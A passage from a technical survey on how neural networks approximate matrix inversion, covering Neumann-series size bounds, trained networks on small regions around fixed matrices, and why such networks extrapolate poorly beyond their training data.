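For fixed δ, the number of weights is d³ times a power of log(1/ε), so it grows slowly as the required accuracy increases. It grows much faster as δ shrinks and the region comes closer to the singular matrices. With ε = 0.01, the number of terms m is 9 for δ = 0.5, 73 for δ = 0.1 and 986 for δ = 0.01. For small δ, m is roughly ln(2/(εδ))/δ, so reducing δ tenfold multiplies m by somewhat more than ten. Reducing ε tenfold at δ = 0.1 adds only about 22 terms. For 2×2 matrices and ε = 0.01, reducing δ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the bound on the number of weights by a factor of about 44.

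These are upper bounds, so a smaller network might reach the same accuracy. Kutyniok and colleagues considered Chebyshev polynomials, which reach the same accuracy with a lower degree than the Neumann series. They kept the Neumann series because Chebyshev polynomials would need either larger networks or coefficients that grow exponentially with the degree.

In their application, the matrices are symmetric with eigenvalues between two positive numbers c and C. Such a matrix may be far from I, so they first multiply it by 1/(c + C). This gives δ = c/(c + C) = 1/(1 + κ), where κ = C/c is the largest condition number the network has to handle. The number of terms therefore grows roughly in proportion to κ. For κ = 100 and ε = 0.01, it is about a thousand.

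Romera and Bárcena-Pétisco (2026), in *A theoretical analysis on the resolution of parametric PDEs via Neural Networks*, reduce the number of weights in two ways. They first factor the partial sum. For example,

I + A + A² + … + A⁷ = (I + A)(I + A²)(I + A⁴).

In this form, a sum of 1024 terms needs 18 matrix multiplications, nine to square A repeatedly and nine to multiply the ten factors. Strassen's algorithm also replaces ordinary matrix multiplication here. It splits each matrix into four blocks and multiplies them with seven block products instead of eight. Repeating the split inside every block reduces the number of scalar products for d×d matrices from d³ to about d^2.81 (the exponent is log₂7). For 16×16 matrices, that means 2,401 instead of 4,096.

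Their network is deeper, however. To keep the intermediate matrices small, they work with A/2 and multiply the result by a power of two whose exponent grows in proportion to m. The number of extra binary digits of accuracy needed in every product is about equal to that exponent, so their bound on the number of layers contains m, while the bound of Kutyniok and colleagues contains log m.

Two other papers improve the dependence on ε. *Solving Parametric PDEs with Radial Basis Functions and Deep Neural Networks* (Lei, Lei and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of weights in the equation-solving network to order d³·(log(1/ε))², removing a factor of (log log(1/ε))². Changing the activation function helps more. If each unit computes the square of max(0, x), a few units can compute x² and xz exactly, so the only remaining error comes from truncating the series. For such networks, *Solving Parametric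 Partial Differential Equations with Deep Rectified Quadratic Unit Neural Networks* (Lei, Shi and Zeng, 2022) proves a bound of d³ times a power of log log(1/ε). These networks are still locally bounded, so they too must fail close enough to a singular matrix.

The ball need not be centred on I. Romera and Bárcena-Pétisco point out that for any fixed matrix P with ‖I − MP‖ < 1,

M⁻¹ = P(I + (I − MP) + (I − MP)² + …).

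If P = M₀⁻¹ for some invertible M₀, and M = M₀ + E, then I − MP = −EM₀⁻¹, whose norm is at most ‖E‖/σ_min(M₀). Since σ_min(M₀) is the distance from M₀ to the nearest singular matrix, the Neumann series converges whenever M is closer to M₀ than that. A Neumann-series network can therefore approximate the inverse on nearly all of the largest ball around M₀ that contains no singular matrices.

However, a single P cannot work for matrices with determinants of both signs. The matrices M with ‖I − MP‖ < 1 are all invertible and form a convex set, so the line segment between any two of them contains no singular matrix, and their determinants have the same sign. A network that handles both signs needs at least two such series and a way to choose between them.

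The series diverges outside its ball. For the 1×1 matrix M = 3, A is −2, and the sum up to the ninth power is −341, while the inverse is 1/3. The ReLU network would not return −341 either, because it approximates products accurately only for inputs in the range it was designed for. The theorem does not bound the network's error outside the ball.

Kutyniok and colleagues choose all the weights by hand and do not analyse whether training would find them. They think approximation theory may matter little in practice compared with the data and the optimisation.

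### Training on small boxes

Ji and colleagues trained ReLU networks on matrices drawn from small regions around a fixed invertible matrix M₀. For 2×2 matrices, they used two regions, one centred on (2 2; 2 3) and one on (2 1; 0 −1), and let each entry vary by up to 0.01 in either direction. For larger matrices, they sampled around the 3×3 matrix with rows (1, 1, 1), (1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 4), and around a 16×16 matrix with entries picked from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2.

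The networks had one or two hidden layers. The 2×2 networks were trained on a million matrices, with 20 passes through the set. The 3×3 networks had 100,000 training matrices, and for the 16×16 networks the program generated new matrices throughout training. The loss was mean squared error, and no network took more than an hour to train. The errors below are average absolute errors on test matrices from the same region, averaged over three runs. The distances from M₀ to the singular set can be calculated from the printed matrices.

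| M₀ | Distance to singular set | Units per hidden layer | Error, one hidden layer | Error, two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2 2; 2 3) | 0.44 | 32 | 2.05 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.52 × 10⁻⁵ |
| (2 1; 0 −1) | 0.87 | 32 | 6.39 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.37 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 3×3 | 0.21 | 72 | 1.53 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.77 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 16×16 | – | 2048 | 2.58 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.68 × 10⁻⁴ |

Among the first three rows, the error is larger for regions closer to singular matrices. We would expect this because the inverse curves more sharply there, but three regions with different matrix sizes are weak evidence for this pattern.

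To judge these errors, we need to know how much the inverse varies within a box. In the first box, every matrix is within 0.02 of the centre, and the nearest singular matrix is more than twenty times that distance from the centre. Returning the inverse of M₀ for every input would give an average error of about 0.012. The one-hidden-layer network's error is about 600 times smaller, so it has clearly learned how the inverse changes. But on such a small box the inverse is almost a linear function of the entries, so fitting it is not a hard test.

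Ji and colleagues also timed their networks, since speed was one of the reasons for using them. Inverting 10,000 matrices exactly on an ordinary processor took 0.075 seconds for 2×2 matrices and 1.196 seconds for 16×16. The one-hidden-layer networks, on a graphics processor with all 10,000 matrices in one batch, took 0.125 and 0.467 seconds. With one matrix at a time, they took more than four seconds at either size. The networks were therefore faster than exact inversion only for 16×16 matrices processed in a batch, and that comparison is between different hardware.

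### The linear rule

The first two terms of the recentred Neumann series give the first-order Taylor approximation of the inverse:

(M₀ + E)⁻¹ ≈ M₀⁻¹ − M₀⁻¹EM₀⁻¹.

For M₀ = (2 2; 2 3) and E = (a b; c d), the top-left entry of this approximation is 1.5 − 2.25a + 1.5b + 1.5c − d, and the bottom-right entry is 1 − a + b + c − d. Call this the linear rule. If P is its output and M = M₀ + E, multiplying out PM makes the terms in E cancel and leaves

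PM = I − (M₀⁻¹E)².

The residual error is therefore at most (‖E‖/σ_min(M₀))². In the first box this bound is at most 0.0021. It reaches 1, the residual error of the zero matrix, when ‖E‖ equals the distance from M₀ to the singular set.

Ji and colleagues show how a network with one hidden layer can compute the linear rule exactly. For each entry of the output, let z be the part of the rule that depends on E. One hidden unit computes max(0, z) and a second computes max(0, −z). Their published formula mistakenly adds the two, which gives |z|, so the network would give the same output for E and −E. The formula should subtract the second term, because z = max(0, z) − max(0, −z).

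This takes 2n² hidden units for n×n matrices, or eight for 2×2. On a bounded box, half as many are enough, because max(0, z + k) − k equals z whenever z ≥ −k, and we can choose k large enough that this inequality holds throughout the box.

A network with eight hidden units, trained on the first box, had an average error of 6.82 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 1.97 × 10⁻⁴ for the linear rule and 2.05 × 10⁻⁵ for the network with 32 hidden units. After training, two of the eight units had all their weights at zero, so only the other six affect the network's output.

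A ReLU network is linear on each piece of input space where the same hidden units are active. Of a million random matrices from the box, 55.7% fell in one piece, 41.7% in another, and the remaining 2.6% in twelve small ones. On the two large pieces, the coefficients for the change in the top-left entry of the inverse are as follows.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear rule | −2.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1 |
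| Network, 55.7% of the box | −2.3034 | 1.5408 | 1.5354 | −1.0260 |
| Network, 41.7% of the box | −2.1860 | 1.4526 | 1.4583 | −0.9698 |

The network's coefficients differ from those of the linear rule by less than 0.07 for all four entries of the inverse. Ji and colleagues conclude that the network has essentially learned a refined linear approximation.

When the top-left entry of M changes, the top-left entry of the inverse changes at a rate of minus its own square. At the centre of the box, where the inverse's entry is 1.5, this rate is −2.25. The network's two slopes, −2.3034 and −2.1860, are correct where that entry is about 1.518 and 1.479, and both values occur in the box. According to the printed weights, the boundary between the two pieces runs nearly along a surface of constant determinant, with the steeper piece on the side of the smaller determinants. The network therefore cuts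 the error to about a third by replacing one linear rule with two, a steeper one for matrices nearer the singular set and a flatter one for the rest.

### The same network outside its box

Ji and colleagues tested their networks only on matrices from the training regions. But they print all the weights of the eight-unit network, so we can calculate its output for any 2×2 matrix.

First we have to settle the units. The printed weights match the reported results only if the network takes and returns deviations in multiples of 0.01. For example, one hidden unit computes

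max(0, 1.5360a − 1.2078b − 0.7597c + 0.6396d − 0.2420),

and Ji and colleagues report that it is active on the piece that covers 41.7% of the box. If a, b, c and d were the raw deviations, all at most 0.01 in size, the expression could never rise above −0.2 and the unit would never be active. In multiples of 0.01 the expression ranges from about −4.4 to 3.9. With these units, the network returns 1.49007 as the top-left entry of the inverse of (2 2; 2 3.01), where the true value is 1.49010.

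Now only the bottom-right entry t of M varies, and the other three stay at 2. At the centre of the box, t is 3.

| t | True inverse | Linear rule | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.01 | (1.49 −0.99; −0.99 0.99) | (1.49 −0.99; −0.99 0.99) | (1.49 −0.99; −0.99 0.99) |
| 2.1 | (10.5 −10; −10 10) | (2.4 −1.9; −1.9 1.9) | (2.37 −1.87; −1.80 1.84) |
| 1.9 | (−9.5 10; 10 −10) | (2.6 −2.1; −2.1 2.1) | (2.56 −2.06; −1.97 2.03) |
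| 6 | (0.75 −0.25; −0.25 0.25) | (−1.5 2; 2 −2) | (−0.95 0.98; 0.49 −0.16) |

Only the first of these matrices is in the box. At t = 2.1, the entries of the network's output are less than a quarter of the size of those in the true inverse, and the residual error is 1.09, slightly more than the zero matrix would give. The matrix crosses the singular set between t = 2.1 and t = 1.9. Over that interval, every entry of the true inverse jumps by 20 and changes sign, while the network's entries change by less than 0.2 and keep their signs.

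Along this line, the network is still accurate some distance outside the box. The bottom-right entry of the inverse is 1/(t − 2) and the linear rule gives 4 − t, so the rule's relative error is (t − 3)². At t = 2.9, ten times as far from the centre as the edge of the box, that error is only 1%. The network's error is about the same there, since it returns 1.101 and the true value is 1.111. A test slightly outside the training region would therefore not have revealed the failure.

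The last row of the table shows a different kind of failure. The matrix (2 2; 2 6) is 1.17 away from the singular set, farther than any training matrix, and its inverse is small. Yet all four entries of the network's output have the wrong sign. This output comes from a single trained network, and another training run might give different numbers for this matrix. But the network was large enough to get it right. If one of its two idle hidden units computed max(0, d − 1), with d now the raw deviation t − 3, that unit would be inactive throughout the box, and suitable output weights would correct all four entries at t = 6 without changing the output for any training matrix.

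## Why examples from one region do not settle the function elsewhere

Changing one idle hidden unit would have corrected the trained network's output at (2 2; 2 6) without altering its output on any training matrix. The networks with and without that change have exactly the same loss on the training matrices and on held-out matrices from the training region, so no measurement made inside the region can show which is better.

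Two functions can agree on one region and differ elsewhere. If F is any function close to 1/x on the interval from 1 to 2, then for every number c, F(x) + c·max(0, x − 2) equals F(x) on that interval but differs from it by 4c at x = 6. Any guarantee outside the region therefore needs an additional assumption, as Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin note in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026). Assuming smoothness rules out the kink at 2 but is not enough for a guarantee.

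### A polynomial that passes for 1/x

Let T be the degree-9 Taylor polynomial of 1/x about 1.5, and write u = (x − 1.5)/1.5. Then 1/x = (2/3)(1 − u + u² − u³ + …), and T stops after the term in u⁹. Summing the terms gives

T(x) = (1 − u¹⁰)/x,

so the relative error of T is exactly u¹⁰. On the training interval u lies between −1/3 and 1/3, and the relative error is at most 1/3¹⁰, or 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. At x = 6, u is 3 and the relative error is 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

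| x | 1/x | T(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99998 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.49999 |
| 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.393 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.167 | −9,841 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 4.98 |
| −1 | −1 | 164 |

On the training interval, T has an average absolute error of about 10⁻⁶. The networks of Ji and colleagues had larger errors, though on a harder task. A learner that returned T would have excellent training and validation scores.

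Raising the degree improves the fit on the interval but worsens it at x = 6. For a Taylor polynomial of degree m, the largest relative error is 1/3^(m+1) on the interval and 3^(m+1) at x = 6. At degree 15, the error on the interval is at most 2.3 × 10⁻⁸, which is smaller than the maximum single-precision rounding error of 6 × 10⁻⁸, but the polynomial's value at x = 6 is about −7.2 million.

The same thing happens with matrices. If we replace x with a matrix M, T becomes the Neumann series around 1.5·I, cut off after the ninth power. For M = 6·I, it gives −9,841·I.

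### How well any test can tell two candidates apart

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, give a formal version of the argument. They call two functions P₁ and P₂ *ε-observationally equivalent* on a training region if their root-mean-square difference over the training distribution is at most ε. Suppose one of the two generates n training examples, and each output carries independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. A test is any rule that guesses from these examples which function generated them. For at least one of the two functions, the probability that the test guesses right is at most

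Φ(√n·ε / 2σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below z. Since Φ(0) = ½, a small ε means the test can do little better than a coin toss. Choosing the candidate with the lower training loss is a test in this sense, and so is choosing by validation loss on examples from the same region.

A test's lower success rate is at most the average of its two success rates, so it is enough to bound the average. For fixed inputs, P₁ and P₂ predict two lists of n outputs, a distance S apart. The best test picks the list nearer to the observed outputs. It fails only when noise moves the outputs more than S/2 towards the wrong list, so it succeeds with probability Φ(S/2σ). Over random inputs, S² averages at most nε². Because Φ(√v/2σ) is increasing and concave in v, the average success rate is at most Φ(ε√n/2σ).

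For 1/x and T, with x uniform between 1 and 2, ε is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁶. With a million examples, the bound is 56% for noise of 0.01 and 92% for noise of 0.001. It approaches 100% as n grows. So the theorem limits what we can learn from a given amount of noisy data, but it does not rule out distinguishing the two functions with more data or less noise.

The training examples for inversion contain no noise apart from rounding, so anyone who had both formulas could tell 1/x from T with one single-precision example at x = 2. But the learner's own error has an effect similar to noise. T and 1/x differ by only 10⁻⁶ on average, so a network with an average error of 10⁻⁵ is about as close to one as to the other, and nobody can tell from its training loss which one it will resemble at x = 6.

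### Examples just past the boundary

A few examples outside the region can distinguish the two candidates better than many inside it. Aguilar and colleagues consider a strip of width δ just past the boundary, containing n′ examples. If ε′ is the root-mean-square difference between the candidates over those examples, the best test identifies the right candidate with probability exactly Φ(√n′·ε′/2σ). If the candidates also differ by at least r·s at distance s past the boundary, for some rate r, then their mean square difference over the strip is at least r²δ²/3. A strip of width √3·ε/r is therefore enough for the root-mean-square difference there to be at least ε, its value inside the region.

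For 1/x and T, that width is about 0.03. A hundred examples spread evenly between 2 and 2.5, with noise of 0.01, allow a success rate of about 86%, compared with at most 56% for the million examples between 1 and 2.

Aguilar and colleagues also tried this as a way of choosing a model. They fitted four formulas to 200 noisy samples of sin(x) on [−π, 0]: a combination of sin x and cos x, polynomials of degree 7 and degree 9, and a straight line. Cross-validation, which repeatedly fits part of the data and scores the fit on the rest, selected the sine–cosine formula in 244 of 300 runs. Scoring each fit on [0, π] selected it every time. But [0, π] is as wide as the training interval, so the result does not show that a thin strip is enough.

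The 81.3% also does not show that the data on [−π, 0] could identify the sine. Some degree-7 polynomial stays within 10⁻⁵ of the sine on that interval, a thousandth of the noise level. By the argument above, if this polynomial had generated the data, cross-validation would still have wrongly picked the sine–cosine formula at least 80% of the time, presumably because that formula has only two coefficients to estimate.

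Examples from outside the training region can only distinguish between functions that differ on those examples. However wide we make the interval, there are other functions that match 1/x throughout it and diverge outside it. The network trained near (2 2; 2 3), for example, could have passed a test just outside its training box and still failed farther away.

### The sine and its Taylor polynomial

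Another of their experiments compares sin(x) with its degree-9 Taylor polynomial about zero. On [−π, π] the root-mean-square difference is 0.0016, about 0.2% of the size of the sine. On [π, 3π] it is about 230. They trained networks with five hidden layers of 256 units on 128 noise-free points from the first interval and tested them on the second. They also tested SINDy, a regression method that fits a formula with few terms (here, powers of x up to the ninth), and TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model. The errors below are mean absolute errors as a percentage of the mean size of the correct values.

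| Learner | Source of the data | Error on [−π, π] | Error on [π, 3π] against the sine | Error on [π, 3π] against the polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, input x | sine | 0.3% | 155.9% | 100.6% |
| Network, input x | polynomial | 0.6% | 154.3% | 100.5% |
| Network, inputs sin x and cos x | sine | 0.3% | 0.3% | 99.8% |
| SINDy | sine | 0.0% | over 9,999% | 42.5% |
| SINDy | polynomial | 0.0% | over 9,999% | 0.0% |
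| TimesFM | sine | – | 8.9% | 99.8% |
| TimesFM | polynomial | – | 9.5% | 99.8% |

Each learner continues in much the same way whichever function the samples came from. SINDy produces something like the polynomial even when the samples come from the sine, and TimesFM produces a wave even when they come from the polynomial. The ordinary network's continuation matches neither function. Giving the network sin x and cos x as inputs solves the problem, but only by including the sine itself among the inputs.

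This experiment has no noise, so the bound on tests gives no information about it, as Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge. The 128 exact points distinguish the two functions, which differ by about 0.007 at the ends of the interval. But the network's error of 0.3% is about three times the average difference between the functions, so the network did not fit the data closely enough to distinguish them.

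### The inverse is a rational function

Inversion is a much more special function than these examples allow for, which seems to undermine the argument. Each entry of the inverse is a rational function, meaning one polynomial divided by another. If two rational functions p₁/q₁ and p₂/q₂ agree throughout some small ball, then the polynomial p₁q₂ − p₂q₁ is zero throughout the ball, and therefore everywhere. The two functions then agree wherever both are defined. So if we consider only rational functions, exact values of the inverse on any open set of matrices, however small, determine the inverse of every invertible matrix, including those on the other side of the singular set.

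If a function is a ratio of polynomials in one variable, each of degree at most d, then its exact values at 2d + 1 points determine it. If two such ratios, p₁/q₁ and p₂/q₂, agree at those points, then p₁q₂ − p₂q₁ is zero at all of them. This polynomial has degree at most 2d, so it must be zero everywhere, and the two ratios are equal. For ratios of linear functions, d = 1, so three values determine 1/x. If we assume more narrowly that f(x) = a·x^β for positive x, two values are enough, because log f(x) is linear in log x. For example, f(1) = 1 and f(2) = ½ give a = 1 and β = −1.

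A weaker assumption is that the function is analytic, meaning that near each point of its domain it equals its Taylor series. Exact values on an open set determine an analytic function only on the connected piece of the domain that contains the set. For example, the function that equals 1/x for positive x and 0 for negative x is analytic at every non-zero number, and it matches 1/x everywhere between 1 and 2. Similarly, a function can equal M⁻¹ for matrices with positive determinant and the zero matrix for those with negative determinant, and still be analytic at every invertible matrix. For invertible symmetric 16×16 matrices, exact data from one of the seventeen connected pieces do not determine the function on the other sixteen.

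### What finite data and finite precision take away

The limit on the degree has to come from outside the data. If x₁, …, x_N are the training inputs, then for every c, the rational function 1/x + c(x − x₁)(x − x₂)⋯(x − x_N) matches every training example exactly.

If an analytic function's values on a set E are known only to within some ε > 0, then however small ε is, they put no limit on the function's value at a point outside E (unless E encloses the point). Trefethen (2019), in *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation*, proves this by constructing a polynomial that is smaller than ε on E and takes any chosen value at the outside point. The difference between T and 1/x behaves in much the same way.

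Trefethen also shows that an extra assumption limits how much the functions can differ outside E. If they are bounded on a larger region around E, two that agree to within ε on E differ at a point z outside E by at most about ε^α, where α is between 0 and 1 and depends on z. This means d correct digits on E become α·d correct digits at z. *Explicit power laws in analytic continuation problems via reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2019) describes this as a general pattern in which the exponent falls to zero away from the data.

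Demanet and Townsend (2016), in *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions*, work out the exponent for equally spaced samples on an interval, assuming the function is analytic and bounded inside an ellipse in the complex plane around the interval. For 1/x between 1 and 2, the ellipse is centred at 1.5 and must stop short of the singular point at 0, so by symmetry it also stops short of 3. With enough samples, each accurate to 6 × 10⁻⁸, their formula gives an error of roughly 2 × 10⁻⁵ at x = 2.1 and 0.015 at x = 2.5, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. It gives no guarantee from x = 3 onwards, because the function 1/x + 10⁻⁸/(3 − x) meets the same assumptions and stays within 10⁻⁸ of 1/x on the training interval, but is infinite at 3. Demanet and Townsend prove that no other method has a meaningfully better worst case under these assumptions.

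A learner that assumes the function is rational can extrapolate further. In *Applications of AAA rational approximation*, Nakatsukasa and Trefethen (2025) review AAA, an algorithm that fits a ratio of polynomials to samples and raises the degree until the fit is accurate enough. Its fits often remain accurate beyond singular points where polynomial fits fail. One of their examples uses the matrix inverse (zI − A)⁻¹, where A is the 20×20 diagonal matrix with entries 0, 1, …, 19. They sampled a fixed random combination of the inverse's entries, which is a rational function of z with singular points at the twenty diagonal entries of A. They took the samples at 100 points on a circle of radius 1.05 around zero, in ordinary 16-digit arithmetic.

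AAA found the singular points 0 and 1, inside the circle, to at least 13 digits, and 2, 3 and 4 to about nine, four and two digits. Beyond those, it returned three more points that bore little relation to the true ones, and it missed the rest. So even with the right kind of function and nearly exact data, AAA recovered only the part of the inverse near the samples. Nakatsukasa and Trefethen add that AAA typically fails on noisy data unless its tolerance is set above the noise, and that no comparably powerful method is known for functions of several variables. The inverse of a general n×n matrix is such a function, with n² variables.

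Common networks aren't restricted to rational functions. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so neither uniqueness result applies to it. A network with a smooth activation such as tanh is analytic on the whole number line, so if it equaled 1/x on an interval of positive numbers, it would equal 1/x for all positive x and grow without bound near zero. A continuous function cannot do that, so the network can only approximate 1/x on the training interval, and a close fit there doesn't limit its values elsewhere.

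### How this differs from "no free lunch"

The argument resembles the "no free lunch" theorems, which people often summarise as "all learning algorithms are equally good". Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) illustrate them with an example in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*. There are eight possible inputs, each with one of two labels, and the learner has seen the labels of six. The other two can be labelled in four ways. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one of these, one right in two, and neither right in the last. If all labellings are equally likely, every algorithm is therefore right half the time, on average, on unseen inputs.

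That assumption makes learning impossible because the labels already seen carry no information about the others. If it held for inversion, examples between 1 and 2 would not even help us predict the inverse of an unseen x = 1.55. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that nobody has justified the assumption. They accept the weaker conclusion that no rule for making predictions from data alone succeeds in every situation where some other rule would.

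The argument about extrapolation needs only two functions, both of which can be smooth, rather than an average over all possible functions. Assuming smoothness removes the no-free-lunch problem between the training examples by making prediction possible there, but it does not rule out T. Examples from just past x = 2 are evidence against T, whereas under the no-free-lunch assumption they would give no information about any other input. Aguilar and colleagues draw the same contrast.

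Sterkenburg and Grünwald also point out that many standard algorithms take a model as well as data, and that we can justify such an algorithm relative to its model. We have a correct model for inversion, since we know that the answer is a ratio of polynomials of known degrees. A standard network trained only on pairs of matrices and inverses is not given that information.

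## How trained networks continue a function beyond their data

Many functions fit the examples from a training region equally well. Training produces one of them, and its behaviour outside the region is fairly predictable. A plain ReLU network usually continues in a straight line from the edge of its data. Networks with saturating units level off, and some networks with very many inputs drift towards a constant. None of these patterns matches the inverse of a matrix, which shrinks towards zero as the matrix grows.

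### What the architecture forces

A ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many convex pieces of input space. A ray from the origin crosses each piece at most once, so it eventually enters a piece that it never leaves, and from there the output along the ray is a straight line. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda, 2020) proves this for any depth, width and weights. It also proves that a network of tanh units, whose outputs saturate at −1 and 1, approaches a constant along every ray. Both the line and the constant may depend on the direction of the ray.

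These results do not establish how far out the last kink lies. A ReLU network with enough units can follow 1/x closely from 1 to 1,000 and become straight only after that. If a network trained between 1 and 2 is already wrong at x = 4, we have to look for the reason in its training.

### What training adds

In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020), Xu, Zhang and colleagues prove that trained ReLU networks approach straight lines at a definite rate. Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer (two layers of weights) and squared loss, in the neural tangent kernel limit. In this limit the network is infinitely wide and gradient descent takes infinitely small steps, so each weight barely moves from its random starting value and we can calculate the trained function exactly. Let v be a direction and f the trained network. As t grows, the slope

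(f(tv + hv) − f(tv)) / h

approaches a constant β_v for every h > 0. To bring the slope within ε of β_v, it is enough to take t of order 1/ε.

The positions of the kinks determine how fast the slope settles. At the point tv, a hidden unit with weights w and bias b computes max(0, t(w·v) + b), so it switches on or off at t = −b/(w·v). If w·v and b are independent standard Gaussian numbers, the fraction of units that switch beyond t = T is arctan(1/T)/π, which is 25% for T = 1, 3.2% for T = 10 and 0.32% for T = 100. Only these units can change the slope beyond T, so it approaches its final value at a rate of 1/T.

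*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) reviews a formula by Pedro Domingos that helps explain why the output usually grows along the ray. For training with infinitely small steps, the output at x equals the initial output plus a sum of contributions from the training examples. Each example's contribution depends on how similarly the network's outputs at x and at that example respond to small changes in the weights. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the response to a first-layer weight is proportional to the input entry that the weight multiplies. Far out on a ray, each example's contribution therefore grows in proportion to t, and the sum grows too unless the contributions cancel.

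The constant in Xu and colleagues' rate depends on the training data, so the theorem does not show that the straight line begins at the edge of the training region. The evidence for that comes from their experiments. They trained networks with two or four layers on quadratic, cosine, square-root and other simple functions of one, two or eight variables. For each of more than 2,000 combinations of dataset and settings, they chose 5,000 random directions and took 100 predictions along each, starting at the edge of the training region and ending ten radii farther out. They fitted a straight line to the predictions along each direction and computed R², the share of the predictions' variance that the line explains. More than 96% of the R² values were above 0.99.

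Over such a long range, R² can be high even for a curved function, but it is still sensitive enough here to distinguish a straight line from a correct continuation. In one dimension, a network that continued x² correctly would have an R² of about 0.96, and one that continued 1/x correctly would have an R² of about 0.69.

Gradient descent is also unlikely to place useful kinks outside the data. A ReLU unit that is inactive on every training example does not affect any training prediction, so the gradient of the loss with respect to its weights is zero. A hidden unit that was inactive on all the training matrices could have corrected the 2×2 network's output at (2 2; 2 6), but training would not have adjusted its weights to do so.

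In practice, a network's weights move during training, which the neural tangent kernel limit leaves out. In *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026) study a different infinite-width limit, in which the weights move a great deal. Training uses stochastic gradient descent with a little added noise and weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. As the noise goes to zero, the trained function has only finitely many kinks, and any two of its distinct hidden units differ on at least one training input in whether they are active, inactive or exactly at their kink.

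When the input is a single number, this result allows at most two kinks outside the training interval, because a unit whose kink lies there is active either on all the training examples or on none. With several inputs, a kink is a hyperplane. A hyperplane that passes between training points continues outside the training region, and the function can bend where a ray crosses it.

### When a straight line is the right answer

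A ReLU network can extrapolate correctly if the target is linear along rays from the origin. Xu and colleagues prove this for linear targets g(x) = β·x and two-layer networks in the neural tangent kernel limit. If the training region contains a connected set that meets every such ray, the network's prediction converges to g everywhere as the number of examples grows. In d dimensions, 2d examples are enough if they consist of d perpendicular vectors and their negatives.

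The condition also matters for ordinary trained networks. In tests with up to 32 inputs, errors outside the training region were small when the training data covered all directions, but much larger when one input was fixed at 0.1 or some inputs always had the same sign. The network's slope can change at zero, so data on one side of zero don't determine the slope on the other side.

Any region of matrices that meets every ray from the origin must contain singular matrices, because every multiple of a singular matrix is singular. A small box around (2 2; 2 3) meets only a narrow cone of rays, so even a linear function of the matrix entries would not satisfy the theorem's condition there.

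The absolute value |x| is linear on each side of its kink at zero. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reports that a ReLU network trained on an interval around zero extrapolates |x| with essentially no error. Such extrapolation requires all the kinks of the target to lie inside the training region. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but if the training data cover only three of them, nothing in the data leads the network to produce the other forty-seven.

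### Why a better fit does not help

Rocha and colleagues measured how more data and more units make the network more accurate inside the training region. On a piece of width h, the straight line joining two points of a curve with constant second derivative f″ is off by up to f″h²/8. Shifting the line by half of that error gives the best line, whose largest error is f″h²/16. In 24 training runs on x², the largest error was between 1.3 and 14.9 times this minimum for the number of pieces the network used, so training did not find the best arrangement of pieces.

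In another test, they trained networks of twelve hidden units on x² between −3 and 3, using 5, 10, 25 and 150 evenly spaced examples. The networks used 10, 10, 11 and 12 kinks respectively, while the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052. The extra data mostly improved the positions of the kinks.

We can work out the best possible fit to 1/x with straight pieces in the same way. Between a and b, the line joining the two endpoints of the graph is off by up to (1/√a − 1/√b)², and lowering the line by half that amount halves the largest error. If n pieces share the error equally between 1 and 2, the largest error is then 0.043/n², or 0.0003 for twelve pieces. The last of the twelve has slope −0.268, and as n grows, the last piece's slope approaches −0.25, the slope of 1/x at x = 2. A better fit therefore brings the continuation closer to the tangent at the edge of the data, but the tangent reaches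 zero at x = 4, where the right answer is 0.25.

### Smooth and saturating units

GELU is a smooth activation function similar to ReLU and common in transformers. A GELU unit computes zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the Gaussian probability defined earlier. This is close to z for large positive z and close to 0 for large negative z, so a single unit grows in only one direction. A trained network usually contains units that grow in opposite directions, so the network can grow in both. For example, the sum of two opposite units, zΦ(z) + (−z)Φ(−z), grows like |z| on both sides.

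Rocha and colleagues trained a GELU network with 64 hidden units on x² between −3 and 3. The input weights were positive for 34 units and negative for 30, and the network's slope was 5.50 far to the right and −5.93 far to the left. It returned about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200, where the correct value is 40,000. Of 15 such networks with widths from 4 to 128, 14 had outputs that grew without limit on both sides. GELU networks become straight along every ray, which follows from Ziyin and colleagues' argument because GELU approaches ReLU far from zero. The measurements also show that the slopes are usually not zero.

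With sigmoid units, which saturate at 0 and 1, the output levels off, but not necessarily at its value on the edge of the data. Rocha and colleagues trained a sigmoid network on the same stretch of x², which is 9 at both edges, and its output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Aguilar and colleagues used tanh units in their network that learned a sine between −π and π, so its output also had to level off eventually, whether its examples came from the sine or from the Taylor polynomial.

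A network can extrapolate well if its units resemble the target function. Xu and colleagues found that tanh networks extrapolate tanh if the training range is wide enough, and that two-layer networks whose units square their input extrapolate quadratic functions. Four-layer networks of squaring units do not, because the extra layers produce polynomials of higher degree.

### Networks that fall back to a constant

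In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) describe a different pattern, in which a network's predictions tend to move towards a constant as its inputs become less like the training data. This constant, the *optimal constant solution*, is the single output that minimises the average training loss if the network has to ignore its input. For squared error, it is the mean of the training outputs. They found this pattern in image and text networks trained on eight datasets with three loss functions, and measured how much each test set differed from the training data by how easily a simple classifier could tell the two apart.

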